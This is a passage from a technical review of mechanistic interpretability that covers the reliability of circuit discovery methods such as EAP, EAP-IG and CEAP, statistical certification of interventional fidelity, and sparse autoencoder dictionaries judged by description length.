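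A worse failure occurs when small changes to an edge's value on the normal prompt don't affect the output. The gradient is then zero, so the edge gets a score of zero even if replacing its value would change the answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) therefore averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts (five in its experiments). This version, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), gave circuits at least as faithful as EAP's on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. But on the indirect object task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on exact scores quickly passed 0.8.

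In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) identify an approximation that remains in EAP-IG. The blends move from one prompt to the other in equal steps, but an edge's value may change unevenly across those steps, and it may change most where it doesn't affect the output. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each gradient by how much the edge's value changed in that step.

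The table adapts their counterexample. The output is the sum of what edges A and B contribute, and the input moves from the altered prompt to the normal one in three steps.

| | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the edge's value at each step | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Gradient at each step | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Exact effect | 2 | 3 |
| EAP: total change × last gradient | 5 | 3 |
| EAP-IG: total change × average gradient | 3.3 | 3 |
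| CEAP: change × gradient, step by step | 2 | 3 |

If the circuit could include only one edge, EAP and EAP-IG would keep A, which matters less. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions. In a real network, edges feed into one another, and isolating a circuit changes the values that pass along them, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

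### How much the circuits overlap

The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. Two 100-edge circuits that share 60 edges have 140 distinct edges between them, so they score 60/140, or about 0.43. The index ranges from 0 for circuits with no shared edges to 1 for identical circuits.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-trained version. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, subject–verb agreement and "greater-than", where the model must complete a span of years with a later year. They repeated the search on 100 bootstrap datasets, each drawn at random from the original prompts with repeats allowed, to imitate the chance involved in collecting prompts. They also tried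 newly generated prompts and paraphrases. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

| Change to the data | Overlap, all cases | Circuit error, all cases | Overlap, five shared cases | Circuit error, five shared cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 44% | 0.43 | 38% |
| New prompts | 0.79 | 30% | 0.75 | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 15% | 0.80 | 15% |

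The overall averages combine dissimilar cases. Subject–verb agreement had no paraphrases, and GPT-2 small's circuit for that task had only one edge, so its perfect overlap of 1.00 means little. The last two columns average only the five model–task combinations with figures for all three changes. In these, the bootstrap circuits overlap about as much as the two circuits in the worked example.

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changes the circuit more than writing new ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with sampling noise while the general mechanism stays the same when prompts are reworded. But for Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task, the error falls from 66 per cent with bootstrap datasets to 15 per cent with new prompts, which is a large gap for resampling alone to explain. The datasets probably differed in some other way, so the bootstrap figures are better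 read on their own. On the same task, the bootstrap circuits have an overlap of 0.67 in GPT-2 small and less than 0.4 in both Llama models.

Some of this variation reflects real differences in an edge's importance between prompts, and the estimator adds noise. When Méloux and colleagues calculated exact effects for two tasks in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP estimates, it often exceeded the mean.

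Averaging reduces both kinds of variation. Over 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean leaves an uncertainty of 5 per cent in the average, and one equal to the mean leaves 10 per cent. These small errors can still change which edges fall above the cut-off. If the last edge kept has a true average of 1.00 and the first one dropped has 0.98, an error of 5 per cent can easily reverse their order. When many edges have scores near the cut-off, nearly identical scores can produce quite different circuits.

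The circuits may share a more stable core of edges. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the greater-than task from GPT-2 small, varying several settings at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. Seven appeared in over 80 per cent of the circuits, while about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10 per cent. The Jaccard index counts core and marginal edges equally, so it can overstate how much two circuits differ in effect.

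The index can also make a circuit look better than it is. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its index averages at least 0.8 under bootstrapping. Two random 100-edge circuits in GPT-2 small would share less than one edge on average, so almost any overlap beats chance. A more useful baseline is the overlap between circuits for different tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built circuits from attention heads and whole MLPs in five models. With EAP-IG, circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, and removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task nearly as much as removing that task's own circuit. Circuits for the same task found by EAP-IG and by another attribution method overlapped by only 0.23.

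Such a circuit may be stable because it consists of parts the model needs for almost everything. When Li and Subramani used individual MLP neurons instead, the circuits were task-specific, but only about 4 per cent of a typical prompt's circuit consisted of neurons that recurred in at least half of the prompts.

### Reducing the noise from sampling

Wu and colleagues separate three kinds of variance that can make circuit discovery look unreliable. Resampling variance is how much the circuit changes when the prompts are a new sample of the same kind. Rephrasing variance is how much it changes when the prompts are reworded. Sample-wise variance is how much a single circuit's faithfulness score varies between prompts. A circuit can score well on average but very badly on particular prompts.

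They expected a better estimator to reduce resampling variance. For each task they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and ran CEAP and EAP-IG on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, keeping each sentence template separate. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful, so CEAP's stability didn't come from choosing the same irrelevant edges every time. The experiments support the expectation that variance would fall, though the theorem about ranking doesn't prove it.

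No estimator can remove the variation in the exact effects, so the other remedy is to use more prompts or make fewer claims. *Certified Circuits* (2026) makes fewer claims by leaving out components whose selection is unstable. The remaining circuit provably stays the same if someone edits a limited number of examples. This doesn't guarantee that the components are correct, because a method with a consistent bias would choose the same wrong ones each time.

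### Different wordings, different circuits

Adding prompts doesn't help if the model uses different mechanisms for them. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and compared the circuits. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

A circuit found on one template can even make the wrong verb form more likely on another. The circuits for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and for a prompt beginning "The teachers the" had more than 700 edges each and an overlap of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one. The prompt's own circuit gave the right form 0.07 more, but the circuit from the senators prompt gave the wrong form 0.22 more.

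This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. If a dataset contains several templates, the averaged circuit blends the circuits for those templates and could stay much the same after paraphrasing.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show that such blending happens. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box and ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The circuit for addition alone had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box questions. The circuit from the mixture had 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. Nearly all of its edges were in at least one of the two single-task circuits, so its high scores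 came from two mechanisms listed as one circuit.

The same thing can happen within a task. Rai and colleagues changed the complexity, syntax or subject matter of prompts for four tasks and tested each circuit on the other variants. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and seven in neither. One-way transfer could mean that one variant's mechanism contains the other's, so the 93 pairs without two-way transfer don't necessarily have wholly separate mechanisms.

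A very different method also found circuits that depend on the template. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace what makes each attention head attend where it does, using a single run and no altered prompts. On the indirect object task, GPT-2's circuits clustered by the order of the names, while the circuits of Pythia, another small model, depended more on minor changes in wording. The effect is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of EAP and its relatives.

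Wu and colleagues hoped that sparse training, which forces most weights to be zero, would make a model use the same compact circuit for every template. They tested code models released by Gao and colleagues on two small Python tasks and found that sparse training had not merged the circuits. They compared the dense and sparse models with the closest overall performance. On a task about closing quotation marks, the overlap between the templates' circuits was 0.37 in the dense model and 0.31 in the sparse one. On a task about "else" and "elif", it was 0.39 in both.

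Among the sparse models, cutting the non-zero weights from 14.8 million to 0.9 million raised the overlap from 0.31 to 0.34 on the first task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the second. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose, and this may be because unrelated computations have to share parts when so few weights are available.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in endless ways, but this goes further than the evidence. Their own agreement templates fell into two groups, and in the experiments by Rai and colleagues, every variant of one task, completing a repeated sequence, transferred in both directions. Endless templates might still use only a few circuits. Still, an engineer who edits a circuit found on one set of templates can't assume that the edit will have the same effect on others.

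Template dependence also makes a complete explanation longer. Choosing 100 of GPT-2 small's edges takes about 970 bits. If a second template's 100-edge circuit shares 60 of those edges, describing it given the first takes about 530 more bits, plus a rule for when each circuit applies. If the two circuits differ only because of sampling noise, those 530 bits describe the noise. Larger samples from each template can distinguish noise from a real difference between templates, because noise shrinks as prompts are added and a real difference remains.

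Two proposals handle paraphrases in opposite ways. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, average the gradients over several paraphrases of each prompt and look for the directions they share, assuming that these reflect the task. In GPT-2 small, their ten top-ranked heads all belonged to the known indirect object circuit. Rai and colleagues instead group prompts by which edges matter for them, then search for a circuit in each group. Averaging makes sense if paraphrases use one mechanism with some noise. If they use different mechanisms, averaging risks producing another blend of mechanisms, so grouping first is safer. Rai and colleagues treat their groups as hypotheses to test, because prompts with similar edge scores need not share a mechanism.

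### Terrible scores on single prompts

Sample-wise variance has a different source. Wu and colleagues define the model's behaviour on a pair of prompts as the change in its preference between two answers, and score a circuit by

unfaithfulness = |1 − (circuit's behaviour / model's behaviour)|,

where zero is best. One agreement prompt scored 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit but around 80 with a larger one, even though they had searched for the circuit on that prompt alone. Averaging over unlike prompts therefore can't be the cause.

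The model's behaviour on that prompt was close to zero, which inflates the ratio just as it inflated some percentages for the indirect object circuit. Suppose the edges in a circuit contribute 9 on one prompt and the omitted edges contribute 1. The model's behaviour is 10 and the circuit misses it by 1, so the unfaithfulness is 0.1. On another prompt, the circuit contributes 1 and the omitted edges contribute −0.9. The model's behaviour is 0.1 and the circuit misses it by only 0.9, but the unfaithfulness is 9.

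Real prompts generally followed this pattern, with weaker behaviour giving worse ratios but smaller absolute gaps. Wu and colleagues attribute this to what they call selective contribution scaling. The most important edges contribute much less on prompts with weak behaviour than on prompts with strong behaviour, while the minor edges contribute about the same. The minor edges, which the circuit leaves out, therefore make up a larger share of the total when behaviour is weak.

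They therefore recommend averaging the behaviour over all prompts before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did. Wu and colleagues argue that because discovery methods select edges by their summed effect, a summed score is the fairer test of what the methods select for.

They call sample-wise variance "largely benign", which is right about the size of the scores but too generous about the circuits. When a model barely prefers one answer, a small gap between the circuit's output and the model's can reverse the choice. A good average can hide such reversals, as it did for the indirect object circuit. Reporting the absolute gap and how often the answers agree, alongside the ratio, would help distinguish real failures from ratios that look extreme only because the denominator is small.

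### A stable score with an unstable circuit

Méloux and colleagues also varied the settings while keeping the data fixed. On the greater-than task, two versions of EAP-IG gave the instruction-trained Llama model circuits of 28 and 10 edges with only three edges in common, an overlap of 0.086. The two circuits had errors of 19 and 20 per cent. Part of the low overlap comes from the difference in size, since a 10-edge circuit wholly inside the larger one would score only 0.36. But seven of the smaller circuit's 10 edges were also missing from the larger one.

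The score may hardly depend on the circuit. On the indirect-object task, five versions that swapped in values from altered prompts found circuits of 3 to 12 edges, and four of these circuits had little in common with the fifth. All five had an error of 69 per cent and the same KL divergence to two figures. The error changed only when the replacement values did. Perhaps these few edges barely affect the output, and the score mainly reflects the effect of the swapped values in the rest of the model. If an empty circuit gets the same score, the result is not evidence for any of the five circuits.

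In other cases the changing edges may not matter for how the circuit is used. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Circuits found from two different samples of examples overlapped by 0.58 to 0.77, but the resulting vectors pointed in nearly the same direction and had similar effects. Each vector averages over many features, so changing a few edges has little effect on it. This similarity supports using the vectors, but it doesn't support a claim that any particular edge is part of the mechanism.

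A third possibility is that the model has several routes to the same answer. Méloux and colleagues do not infer this from instability alone, because small samples and rough estimates also produce different circuits. The amount of overlap between circuits does not settle the question either. In the experiments by Rai and colleagues, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one. Hanna and colleagues found an overlap of 0.58 between a circuit for naming a capital's country and a circuit for naming a thing's category. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on categories.

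Interventions are more informative than counting edges. A researcher can run each circuit on the other's prompts, then run only the edges they share. If the shared edges do as well as either circuit on both ordinary and altered inputs, the other edges are unnecessary and the shorter explanation is better. If the shared edges fail, the researcher can remove each circuit's unique edges from the full model separately, then together. If only the combined removal destroys the behaviour, the model has two routes, and a complete explanation must include both.

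## A compressed digit classifier under mild and severe interventions

Sampling error affects an explanation's score as well as the choice of its parts. If an explanation agrees with a network on 92 per cent of 200 swaps, the true rate could easily be 88 or 95 per cent. The true rate would also be different for a different kind of swap. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee examines both problems on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The explanations are smaller versions of the network.

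### Shrinking a layer and swapping its units

The network receives 784 pixel values, passes them through two hidden layers of 512 units each and returns a digit. It is right on more than 98 per cent of test images. Asiaee cuts the second hidden layer to 64, 128 or 256 units by four methods:

- Hard pruning sets the unwanted units to zero and deletes their outgoing weights.
- Soft replacement merges units by means of learned linear formulas, which the remaining weights absorb.
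- Variance-based pruning removes the units whose activations vary least across the training images.
- Random pruning removes units at random.

The compression is modest because the first hidden layer keeps its full size. The version with 256 units has about 80 per cent of the original's parameters, and the version with 64 units still has about 65 per cent.

Each trial uses two images, a base and a source. Each kept unit has a probability *p* of taking its value from the source instead of the base. Asiaee makes the same swaps in the original network and checks whether both networks return the same digit. Fidelity here is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of trials on which the two networks agree. At *p* = 0 no values are swapped, so the test would measure only behavioural fidelity. In a version with 256 units, *p* = 0.1 swaps about 26 of them and *p* = 0.5 swaps about 128.

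A made-up example shows why the small network is more likely to disagree with the original when more units are swapped. Suppose the base is a 3 and the source is an 8. Each of ten kept units adds one point to the digit in the image that supplied its value. The removed units exist only in the original network and always keep their base values, so together they add three points to the 3. After one swap, both networks return 3, the original by 12 points to 1 and the small one by 9 to 1. After six swaps, the original returns 3 by 7 to 6, but the small one returns 8 by 6 to 4. Severe swaps bring the two digits' scores close together, so the removed units can decide the answer.

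*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026), a companion paper, proves a general version of this. For any tolerance ε, the rate of disagreement is at most the chance that the original's top-scoring digit leads the runner-up by 2ε or less, plus the chance that compression changes some digit's score by more than ε. The first chance stays the same however good the compression is. In the companion paper's tests on a network of the same design, compressed versions with 256 units classified 98 per cent of ordinary images correctly but agreed with the original on only about 78 per cent of trials at *p* = 0.5.

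### Why the swap probability belongs in the claim

Asiaee certifies a fidelity of 0.90 if the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval reaches that level. At *p* = 0.5, none of the 12 compressed networks qualifies, and the highest fidelity estimate is 0.689. At *p* = 0.1, every network in the table qualifies except the variance-based one with 64 units.

| Method | Units kept | Fidelity at *p* = 0.1 | Fidelity at *p* = 0.5 |
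|---|---|---|---|
| Soft replacement | 64 | 0.929 | 0.462 |
| Soft replacement | 128 | 0.956 | 0.483 |
| Soft replacement | 256 | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Variance-based | 64 | 0.633 | 0.364 |
| Variance-based | 128 | 0.917 | 0.493 |
| Variance-based | 256 | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Random | 256 | 0.954 | 0.521 |

Saying that the half-size network has a fidelity of 0.99 is incomplete, because the same network has a fidelity of 0.69 under harsher swaps. Pîslar and colleagues point out that causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange tests, doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate. The theory therefore doesn't settle which figure to use.

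Relying on either value of *p* alone could be misleading. A mild swap may rarely change the original network's answer, so a small network can score well just by classifying the base image correctly. It would help to know how often the swap changes the original's answer. A severe swap mixes activations from two images into a combination that perhaps no real image produces, so a failure under that swap may matter little in practice. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, from weak to strong.

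The best method depends more on the number of units than on *p*. Soft replacement is best at 64 units and variance-based pruning at 256, under both mild and severe swaps. The order changes with *p* only at 128 units, where the two estimates at *p* = 0.5 are too close to show which method is better. But the size of the gap between the methods depends heavily on *p*. At 256 units, it is less than a percentage point under mild swaps and 13 points under severe ones.

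Comparisons between sizes need more care, because the same *p* disturbs the pruned network more than the original. With 64 units kept and *p* = 0.5, a swap changes 32 units, which is half of the pruned network but only a sixteenth of the original's 512 units. Some of the low fidelity at small sizes therefore comes from the design of the test.

Random pruning also reaches 0.90 at *p* = 0.1 with 256 units, so a certificate at that level is evidence that the layer has more units than it needs, but not that a method has found the important ones. The methods are easier to tell apart in smaller versions. With 32 units kept, soft replacement scored 0.824 under mild swaps and random pruning scored 0.196.

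The results for hard pruning look wrong. Its fidelity was about 0.10 at every size, roughly what guessing among ten digits would give. Even with 384 units kept and mild swaps, it scored 0.101, while random pruning scored 0.988. Asiaee doesn't explain this, but a fault in how these networks were selected or built seems more likely than a real weakness of setting units to zero.

Variance-based pruning succeeded but has a different problem, which is that its choice of units depends on how they are scaled. Multiplying a unit's activations by 0.1 and its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's answers unchanged, because in this kind of network the two changes cancel. But the unit's variance falls to a hundredth of what it was, so the method may now remove it. In the companion paper, random rescaling like this in an image classifier reduced the overlap between the units kept before and after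 to 0.35, about the overlap expected between two random halves of the units. A selection rule that also accounts for the outgoing weights kept exactly the same units.

The disagreement measure also matters, but mainly under severe swaps. Asiaee compared three measures: whether the digits differ, the KL divergence between the output probabilities, and the distance between the outputs, with the last two capped. Up to *p* = 0.2, all three gave fidelities between 0.94 and 0.99. Their confidence intervals overlapped, but were 0.067 wide, so small differences could have gone unnoticed. At *p* = 0.5, fidelity was 0.674 when counting different digits and 0.578 with KL divergence, and the intervals did not overlap.

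Both numbers are correct because they measure different kinds of disagreement. If one network gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.51 and the other gives it 0.49, they may return different digits although their probabilities are nearly identical. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.55, both networks return 3 but the KL divergence is large. A claim about fidelity therefore has to specify the measure of disagreement as well as the inputs and the interventions.

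### How many swaps are enough

With those choices fixed, the fidelity is an average over a defined population, and standard statistics can estimate it from a sample. Asiaee starts with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1. With *n* trials and a permitted chance of error δ, the estimate lies within

half-width = √( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* )

of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. For a half-width of 0.02 at 95 per cent confidence,

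*n* = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.02²) = 3.689 / 0.0008 ≈ 4,600 trials.

Halving the width to 0.01 takes four times as many, about 18,400.

This guarantee covers one look at the data, at a sample size chosen in advance. Researchers often look after 100 trials, then after 500 and 1,000, and stop once the result is good enough. Each look is another chance for a lucky streak to pass the threshold. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) describes the same habit in tests of website designs. Someone who keeps collecting data until a result is statistically significant will always get one eventually, even when there is no effect. With 10,000 observations, the false positive rate can already be more than double the stated rate.

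A confidence sequence solves this problem. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that *all* contain the true value with the stated probability, so the researcher can stop at any time and for any reason. Asiaee's simplest version divides the permitted 5 per cent error among the sample sizes. Size *n* gets a share of 6/(π²*n*²), and the shares add up to one. After 5,000 trials, the half-width is 0.046, compared with 0.019 for the fixed-sample interval. Reaching 0.02 would take about 31,000 trials instead of 4,600. Howard and colleagues show that better constructions can stay within twice the width of ordinary intervals over a very wide range of sample sizes.

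Hoeffding's width depends only on the number of trials, so a perfect record of agreement doesn't narrow it. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) uses the scores. To test whether the rate of disagreement could be 10 per cent, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on agreement. At the largest bet Asiaee allows, every agreement multiplies the money by 1.05 and every disagreement by 0.55. If the true rate is 10 per cent, the game is fair, since 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, and the gambler has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the gambler does reach 20 dollars, the researcher can reject the 10 per cent rate with 95 per cent confidence.

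If every trial is an agreement, the money grows by a factor of 20 in 62 trials. In Asiaee's experiment, comparing the original network with itself took 64 trials to certify 0.90. One disagreement cancels the gains from about 12 agreements, so less faithful networks take longer to certify.

| Network at *p* = 0.1 | Level certified | Trials, Hoeffding | Trials, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-based, 256 units | 0.90 | 1,141 | 64 |
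| Soft replacement, 256 units | 0.90 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Soft replacement, 256 units | 0.95 | 9,849 | 342 |
| Soft replacement, 64 units | 0.90 | not within 10,000 | 1,813 |

Betting usually reduced the number of trials by a factor of 10 to 30. Asiaee also tested the intervals by checking them after every ten trials and trying to stop at a misleading moment. Over 500 such runs, the 95 per cent intervals still contained the true value 96.6 per cent of the time.

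Asiaee also tried directing the swaps towards likely failures. Without a correction, this would underestimate fidelity, so each result is weighted by its probability under the original plan divided by its probability under the new one. The weighted average then still refers to the original population of swaps. In the two comparisons with repeated runs, however, plain random sampling needed the fewest trials at the median. It took 88 trials to show that a poor network was below 0.70, against 118 for the best directed method, and 1,217 to certify a good one, against 1,708. Directed sampling may still be useful for collecting examples of failure.

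### Reporting the best of many candidates

Even a valid confidence sequence covers only one explanation chosen in advance. If a researcher tests 12 networks with separate 95 per cent intervals and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is 46 per cent. The highest estimate is also the most likely to have been inflated by chance.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the permitted error by the number of candidates. For 12 candidates, this raises the fixed-sample calculation from about 4,600 trials per candidate to about 7,700. The number of trials per candidate grows slowly because it depends only on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Testing all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small would take about 17,600 trials per edge, or more than 570 million runs in total.

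Asiaee recommends reporting corrected intervals, but the half-width of 0.046 given for the 12 digit networks at *p* = 0.5 includes no correction. The corrected figure would be about 0.049. The difference is unimportant because the best network is far below 0.90 either way.

To find which of two explanations is better, running both on the same swaps is more efficient than comparing separate intervals. At 256 units and *p* = 0.5, soft replacement agreed with the original about 3.3 percentage points more often than random pruning. The betting margin of 1.6 points is small enough to show that soft replacement is better, but Hoeffding's margin of 6.7 points is not.

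### Three heads or thirteen in GPT-2

Asiaee applied the same statistics to the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Each trial starts from an altered prompt and restores some attention heads to their values on the normal prompt. With *g* for the logit difference between the right and wrong names, the score is

recovery = (*g* after restoring − *g* altered) / (*g* normal − *g* altered),

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1.

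| Heads restored | Average recovery | Trials to certify 0.95 by betting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 357 |

After 2,000 trials, the betting intervals extend only about 0.005 on either side of these averages. Choosing three heads out of 144 takes about 19 bits, and choosing 13 takes about 60. The ten extra heads triple the description length but add less than one percentage point of recovery. On these two criteria alone, three heads look like the better explanation for most purposes. Asiaee suggests that returns diminish after the core Name Mover Heads, which copy the name to the output.

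But we would expect a flat curve from restoring late parts of a circuit, even if the earlier parts are essential. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". Restoring the neuron's normal value alone brings back the answer, because that value already reflects the information the head copied. An explanation that included only the neuron would therefore have perfect recovery despite omitting the head.

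The Name Mover Heads are like the neuron in that their normal values already include the effects of earlier heads, so high recovery doesn't show that the circuit is complete. Testing completeness requires removing parts, as Wang and colleagues did.

Testing heads one at a time also cannot show whether they interact. Suppose two heads have values *a* and *b*, both normally 0, and the output could be either *a* + *b* or *a* + *b* + *ab*. Changing one head at a time gives the same result under both formulas, but setting both heads to 1 gives 2 under the first and 3 under the second. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, looked for such an interaction between a Name Mover Head and an earlier head that influences it. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the Name Mover Head's own effect by only 2.62 per cent of its typical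 size. They consider the result exploratory, but it suggests that researchers can add up separate measurements for this pair without much error.

### What clipping hides

Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 makes Hoeffding's inequality and the betting method easy to apply. It also prevents a prompt with a tiny denominator from dominating the average. Asiaee argues that extreme values often come from unnatural interventions anyway.

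The limit gives a circuit that pushes the model towards the wrong name the same score as one that does nothing. In tests by Rai and colleagues, a GPT-2 circuit found on indirect object prompts with three people had an average faithfulness of −0.85 on prompts of the same kind. If every prompt scored −0.85, the clipped average would be zero. The limit also gives a perfect 1 to a circuit that overshoots the full model on every prompt, although overshooting is an error too.

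Leaving the scores unclipped also has a drawback, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same ratio without limits and chooses the smallest circuit that averages at least 85 per cent. If two prompts score 0.4 and 1.6, the unclipped average is 1.0, while the clipped average is 0.7. A better measure of fidelity would be each score's distance from 1, capped at 1. Both prompts would then have an error of 0.6, and the statistical guarantees would still apply.

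### A precise estimate of the wrong quantity

These guarantees all hold only on average, so a fidelity of 0.95 permits one failure in 20, and the failures could all occur on the same kind of input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues a stricter guarantee, that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the network's for *every* input in a defined region.

Asiaee states a more basic limit: the method certifies the estimate of a chosen score under a chosen distribution, but it can't guarantee that the score captures the mechanism. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) illustrates this by comparing circuits of equal size that the same search method found for the same task. It reports cases in which the circuit with the better faithfulness score performs worse on new prompts. In those cases, narrower confidence intervals would make a researcher more confident in the worse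 circuit.

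## Sparse autoencoders compared with random baselines

One neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions as a dictionary of features. Researchers then describe and edit these features and build circuits from them, so a mistake in the dictionary carries over to all of that work.

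### How an SAE rewrites an activation

GPT-2 small holds 768 numbers for each token between layers. An SAE's encoder reads such a list and computes a score for every feature in a dictionary, which is usually many times longer than the list, then sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder stores one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by its score and adds up the results, plus a constant, to reconstruct the activation. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

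loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the scores.

The second term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Several newer designs limit the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores for each activation, BatchTopK sets one limit for a whole batch of activations, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Scores of 3 and 4 reconstruct it perfectly, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.7. If we add the direction (0.6, 0.8), a score of 5 on that feature alone gives the same perfect reconstruction for a penalty of 0.5. The loss is lower with the new feature, even though it is only a mixture of the first two. At the extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every activation in the data is a lookup table, which reconstructs each activation perfectly with a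 single active feature.

### Counting bits instead of active features

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use description length to avoid this outcome. A sender transmits the decoder once, then states which features are active for each activation and how strongly. With *D* features in the dictionary, L0 of them active and *B* bits for each score, this takes at most about

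bits per activation = L0 × (*B* + log₂ *D*).

The table applies the formula to three invented dictionaries with the same reconstruction error and five bits per score.

| Dictionary | Features | Active features | Bits per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 64 | 20 | 20 × (5 + 6) = 220 |
| Medium | 1,024 | 8 | 8 × (5 + 10) = 120 |
| Wide | 1,048,576 | 6 | 6 × (5 + 20) = 150 |

The medium dictionary gives the shortest description. Choosing by sparsity alone would select the wide dictionary because it has two fewer active features, but each of its active features takes ten more bits to identify.

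For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token at seven bits per score. Sending the 768 numbers directly would take 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. One of them explained in the comments on the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* that they got this figure by multiplying 1,999 bits by the seven bits for the score. The formula adds them, which gives about 2,006 bits, still more than the SAE needs. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as they acknowledge in the paper, because the SAE captures only 93 per cent of the variance and the alternatives lose nothing.

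These counts also leave out the decoder. At eight bits per number, the GPT-2 decoder takes about 154 million bits. With a saving of roughly 4,000 bits per token, it takes about 39,000 tokens to offset that. A dictionary with one entry per activation never saves enough to offset its decoder, because the decoder contains the whole dataset.

Counting bits also helps decide when a mixture of two features should have its own entry. Suppose features A and B are each present in 10 per cent of activations. Stating whether each is present takes 0.94 bits on average. If they are independent, they occur together 1 per cent of the time, and separate entries for "A only", "B only" and "both" take 0.95 bits, even though fewer features are active on average. If A and B occur together 8 per cent of the time, the three entries take only 0.69 bits, so the extra entry is worthwhile.

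A short code can still be unreadable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require "independent additivity", meaning that the explanation of several active features together is roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Otherwise, a reader might have to learn how features interact, and 25,000 features form more than 300 million pairs. The requirement rules out complicated decoders that might compress better. It still allows features to form a tree in which "bird" can be active only if "animal" is. This saves bits because the sender doesn't need to specify whether "bird" is active when "animal" is not.

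Ayonrinde and colleagues expect additivity to help with interventions too, since one could then understand a change to one feature without considering the others. This holds for the reconstructed activation, which is a sum, but not necessarily for the model's output, because two changes can interact in the later, non-linear layers.

They tested the method on images of handwritten digits by training SAEs of different widths to the same error. An intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. Narrower dictionaries contained small fragments of digits, and wider ones contained near-copies of whole digits. The result fits the theory well, but these SAEs described images rather than a network's activations, so the experiment could not test whether the strokes have a causal role in a computation.

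*Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* describes a case in which the same dictionary gives different explanations of the same activations, with equal sparsity and equal error. The paper suggests using description length to choose between them.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

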